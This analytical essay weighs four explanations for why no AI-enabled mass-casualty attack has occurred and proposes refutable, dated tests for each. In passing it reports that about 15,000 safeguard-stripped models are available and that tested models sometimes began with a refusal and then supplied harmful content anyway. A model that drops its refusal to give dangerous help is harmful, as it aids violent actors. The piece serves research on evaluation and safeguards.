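**Not yet.** A supporter of the not-yet explanation can always say that the next model will be the dangerous one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials similarly feared that terrorists would soon use weapons of mass destruction, but terrorists have since experimented only with crude ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* reprints the abstract of an article that recounts this history and argues that AI and synthetic biology have changed the situation. It argues that the new alarm deserves more trust than the old one because industry leaders, rather than politicians, are raising it. That is a reason to listen, but it doesn't show that any model has crossed a threshold.

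Moving the threshold is legitimate if someone has found a specific fault in the old models and checked that newer ones lack it. The reanalysis of the 2025 laboratory trial did this when it traced many of the cloning failures to bad advice and found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The new threshold should also be set before the next result. Anthropic only partly met these conditions. It had a good reason to lower its limit on critical failures and did so before testing Mythos Preview, but only after an earlier model had come close to the old limit.

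**Bottleneck.** When AI makes one step easier, a supporter of the bottleneck explanation can point to the next step as the obstacle. If novices learn to plan, the obstacle becomes laboratory technique, then materials, then releasing the result. This is often true, but the risk may still have risen. To use invented numbers, if a novice has a 10% chance of getting through each of three steps, the overall chance is one in 1,000. If AI raises the chance at the planning step to 50%, the overall chance becomes one in 200, which is five times as high, even though laboratory work is now a tighter bottleneck than planning.

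There are two good replies to this arithmetic. A later step may be so close to impossible that a fivefold increase in attempts reaching it would still leave the chance of success near zero. Or the people who need AI to get past the planning step may be less able than those who planned unaided, and so do worse in the lab. Researchers can check both replies by measuring the later steps. Some writers on biosecurity already argue that the hardest part of a high-consequence attack is finding out whether a new pathogen spreads. That argument is fair if they make it before anyone shows that the earlier steps have become easy, although this difficulty matters much less for known pathogens.

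Every year without a catastrophe is consistent with safeguards working, and the people they deter leave no record. Safeguards do deter some people, since members of criminal forums warn each other that AI companies talk to the police. But supporters of this explanation also have to say why people afraid to ask Claude don't use a model stripped of its safeguards instead. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a keyword search on Hugging Face turns up 15,000 such models. Cost, weaker performance and ignorance are all possible answers, and researchers can check each of them. The explanation becomes untestable only if its supporters replace each failed answer with another.

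An explanation that combines weak models with safeguards also needs rough dates for each. Anthropic's classifiers date from mid-2025, so they can't explain why no catastrophe happened in 2023 and 2024. Amodei can consistently say that models were too weak in those years, but he then needs to say roughly when safeguards replaced weakness as the reason.

The **low-demand** explanation is that very few people want mass casualties, so its supporters can call each case an exception. Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda's weapons research and the discussions in Boko Haram would all be exceptions. The Red Fort cell would be another if Casper is right that people in that case consulted AI models about toxic compounds such as ricin, and if the cell wanted the compounds for mass killing.

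Unless supporters put a number on "very few", they can keep making exceptions for new attempts. If it means an average of two serious attempts a year, the probability of six or more in one year is under 2%, and a supporter who sees six should give up the claim. Defining an attempt by what the person did, such as acquiring materials, would also help. Otherwise a supporter can dismiss any failed plot by saying that the plotter never really meant it.

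### Versions that could lose

The table gives one refutable version of each explanation. Its numbers are proposals, and a supporter who finds them unfair can choose others, as long as they do so before the results come in.

| Explanation | Claim | Date and measurement | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | With the best models and no classifiers, novices complete the core tasks of the 2025 laboratory trial at least twice as often as novices with only the internet | A repeat of the trial by the end of 2028, with about 250 people per group | The 95% interval for the risk ratio lies entirely below 2 |
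| Bottleneck | Even with those models, no more than one novice in five can take a single batch of harmless virus from plan to finished product in eight weeks | A trial by the end of 2028, with 150 people using AI | The 95% interval for the success rate lies entirely above 20%, which takes about 40 successes |
| Safeguards | Once an open-weight model is as much help in biology as Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, people will use such models in attempts at mass killing, and at least three cases will come to light | If outside testers find such a model by the end of 2027, a count of cases from 2028 to 2030 | No cases |
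| Low demand | Worldwide, an average of no more than ten people a year take a concrete step, such as acquiring materials, towards killing hundreds or more | An independent review of court records, seized devices and accounts that developers flagged, covering 2028 | Twenty or more people |

The first trial is large enough to refute the claimed doubling of the success rate. If both groups succeeded as often as the internet group did in 2025, the interval for the risk ratio would run from about 0.5 to 1.9, which excludes a doubling. The results could also fit both the not-yet and bottleneck versions. If AI raised the success rate from 7% to 15%, better models would have helped a good deal, but most novices would still fail.

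In the safeguard version, the figure of three cases comes from the rule of three, and predicting that many depends on the share of attempts the police notice. Someone who thinks the police notice one in thirty has to expect about 90 attempts over the three years to predict three cases. A supporter who expects fewer attempts should ask for a longer count or a search that would find a larger share of them.

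The low-demand explanation, that few people attempt such misuse, is easier to refute than to confirm. If the true average were ten attempts a year, twenty or more would turn up in only about one year in 300, so finding twenty would be strong evidence against an average that low. Finding two would do little to confirm the explanation, because most people who try may leave no trace.

Someone who won't accept any date or result as a test of their explanation isn't making a prediction. They may still be right, but what they say about the evidence gives other people no reason to change their minds.

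Written criteria matter most when an event nearly qualifies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a question on whether a government would restrict the release of an AI system. An export-control directive then suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the directive didn't count, because the criterion required a restriction on release and the models were already out. Without a criterion, forecasters who expected early restrictions and those who expected late ones could both have claimed to be right. They had already done something similar when Anthropic chose to withhold its Mythos model. The first group took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while the second argued that voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary.

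A test result can change supporters' confidence in an explanation without proving or refuting it. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of an epidemic under several possible test results and several sets of precautions. Anyone who holds one of the four explanations could do the same and publish in advance how far each result would change their confidence. Critics could then check whether they changed their estimates as they said they would.

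### Nine predictions about the first attack

Casper and his co-authors have gone further than most in making predictions. Their paper studies how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major terrorist attack. According to the Belfer Center, it makes nine predictions about how the first such attack may occur and outlines two hypothetical scenarios for one.

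Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the paper defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds to define a critical incident or risk. These thresholds are more precise than "mass casualties or comparable damage" and make the size of an event easy to judge, but they don't show whether AI enabled it.

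In the same interview, Casper says that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks a developer who uses every available safeguard can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly so. This prediction mainly helps test the safeguard explanation. If safeguards work, attackers should end up using open-weight models, whereas if safeguards make little difference, they should use whatever is popular, which mostly means closed models such as ChatGPT. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an attack has a 70% chance of involving an open-weight model when safeguards work and a 25% chance when they don't, an open-weight attack would favour the safeguard explanation by 2.8 to 1.

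The part about closed models is harder to refute, because after any attack that used one, people could conclude that its safeguards must have been poor. To avoid this, outside testers would have to rate the safeguards of the leading closed models now, before anyone knows which one an attacker will use.

The evidence about bottlenecks would depend on which kind of attack came first. A cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage would barely help distinguish the bottleneck explanation from the not-yet explanation, but a biological attack by someone without training would be strong evidence against the bottleneck explanation. Neither would be much evidence against the low-demand explanation, which allows for exceptions.

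All nine predictions are about how a major attack will occur, so they could all be correct whether such attacks happen every year or the first comes in 2080. Nobody can refute any of them until a major attack happens. Even then, a single attack would test each prediction only once, and the nine tests wouldn't be independent.

Casper is much vaguer about timing, speaking of "credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now". A risk can be credible even if nothing happens, so the absence of attacks in 2027 and 2028 wouldn't contradict him. He also argues that any harmful AI capability that can exist will eventually spread widely. If so, safeguards on closed models will matter less and less, but an attack will still need someone who wants to carry it out and can finish it.

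His one forecast with a rough date is that an open-weight model may match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute could check this with the tests it already runs. The result would show whether open-weight models are still about six months behind, and when hacking could start to serve as a test of the safeguard explanation.

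### What outsiders can't see

Attempts can stay hidden for years. Former Boko Haram members say that the group has used AI since 2023, but the researcher who reports this in Homeland Security News Wire interviewed them only in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. A 2024 count of terrorist groups with AI units would probably have missed this one. Any 2026 count is likely to have similar gaps, which interviews and trials may fill by 2028 or 2029.

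Governments may know of plots that they keep secret. An official who says that the classified evidence supports one explanation might be right, but such claims can be badly wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq, American policymakers relied on defectors' false accounts and their own faulty assumptions about Iraqi weapons. A legislature could reduce the problem by having a committee with security clearance publish only the number of serious attempts each year and how many involved AI.

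AI companies choose what to publish, and their reports probably lean towards the safeguard explanation, because a blocked request shows that a safeguard worked, while a dangerous answer that got through is embarrassing and may lead to lawsuits. Casper also recommends restricting suspicious users without telling them. This may well be good for security, but it makes it harder for outsiders to count restrictions, because users can't report a restriction they don't know about and only the company would have a record of it. He also says that forecasts about biological and chemical terrorism are especially uncertain because there is less open research on these threats, and that nobody knows how much the models could do if someone drew out their full abilities.

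Even when a case is public, people disagree about whether AI mattered. In June 2025 the police in New York arrested someone for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and the suspect claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, lists this case with the Las Vegas explosion and the Finnish school stabbing and concludes that AI's specific effect is hard to determine in each. But an AI-generated explanation in OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the technology's role in terrorist attacks "pivotal" because chatbots supplied information that facilitated the harm. By that standard, any source that supplied such information, including a library book, could be pivotal.

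Tech Against Terrorism's count of deaths "linked" to AI has a similar problem. The count covers cases involving at least 11 AI tools, according to the German crime-prevention organisation Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). A linked death might have happened even if the attacker had had no chatbot. To judge that, investigators need to know what the attacker could already do, what help the chatbot added, and whether the attacker used that help. A panel could ask these three questions in the same order for every case, and it should be allowed to answer "can't tell".

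Publishing a good test can also help attackers by showing them which questions to ask. When Tech Against Terrorism released its benchmark, it replaced compound names and procedural details with general descriptions, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. Readers can see that models fully refused 57% of the requests and that in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied content anyway. Without the redacted details, readers can't repeat the test or check the grading. Giving the full version to a few outside reviewers, who would publish only whether the grades held up, would solve most of this problem.

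Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, calls the results a lower bound because the testers asked each question only once. They are a lower bound on how much a persistent user could get a model to say, but not on how many attacks would succeed, since nobody tried to act on the answers.

Some tests are too dangerous to run. Researchers can't ask novices to make a real pathogen, so anyone who dislikes a trial's result can object that a real weapon would have been harder or easier to make. That objection may be sound, but supporters of the not-yet and bottleneck explanations could use it to reject any unwelcome result unless they agreed, before the trial started, that a harmless virus is a fair substitute.
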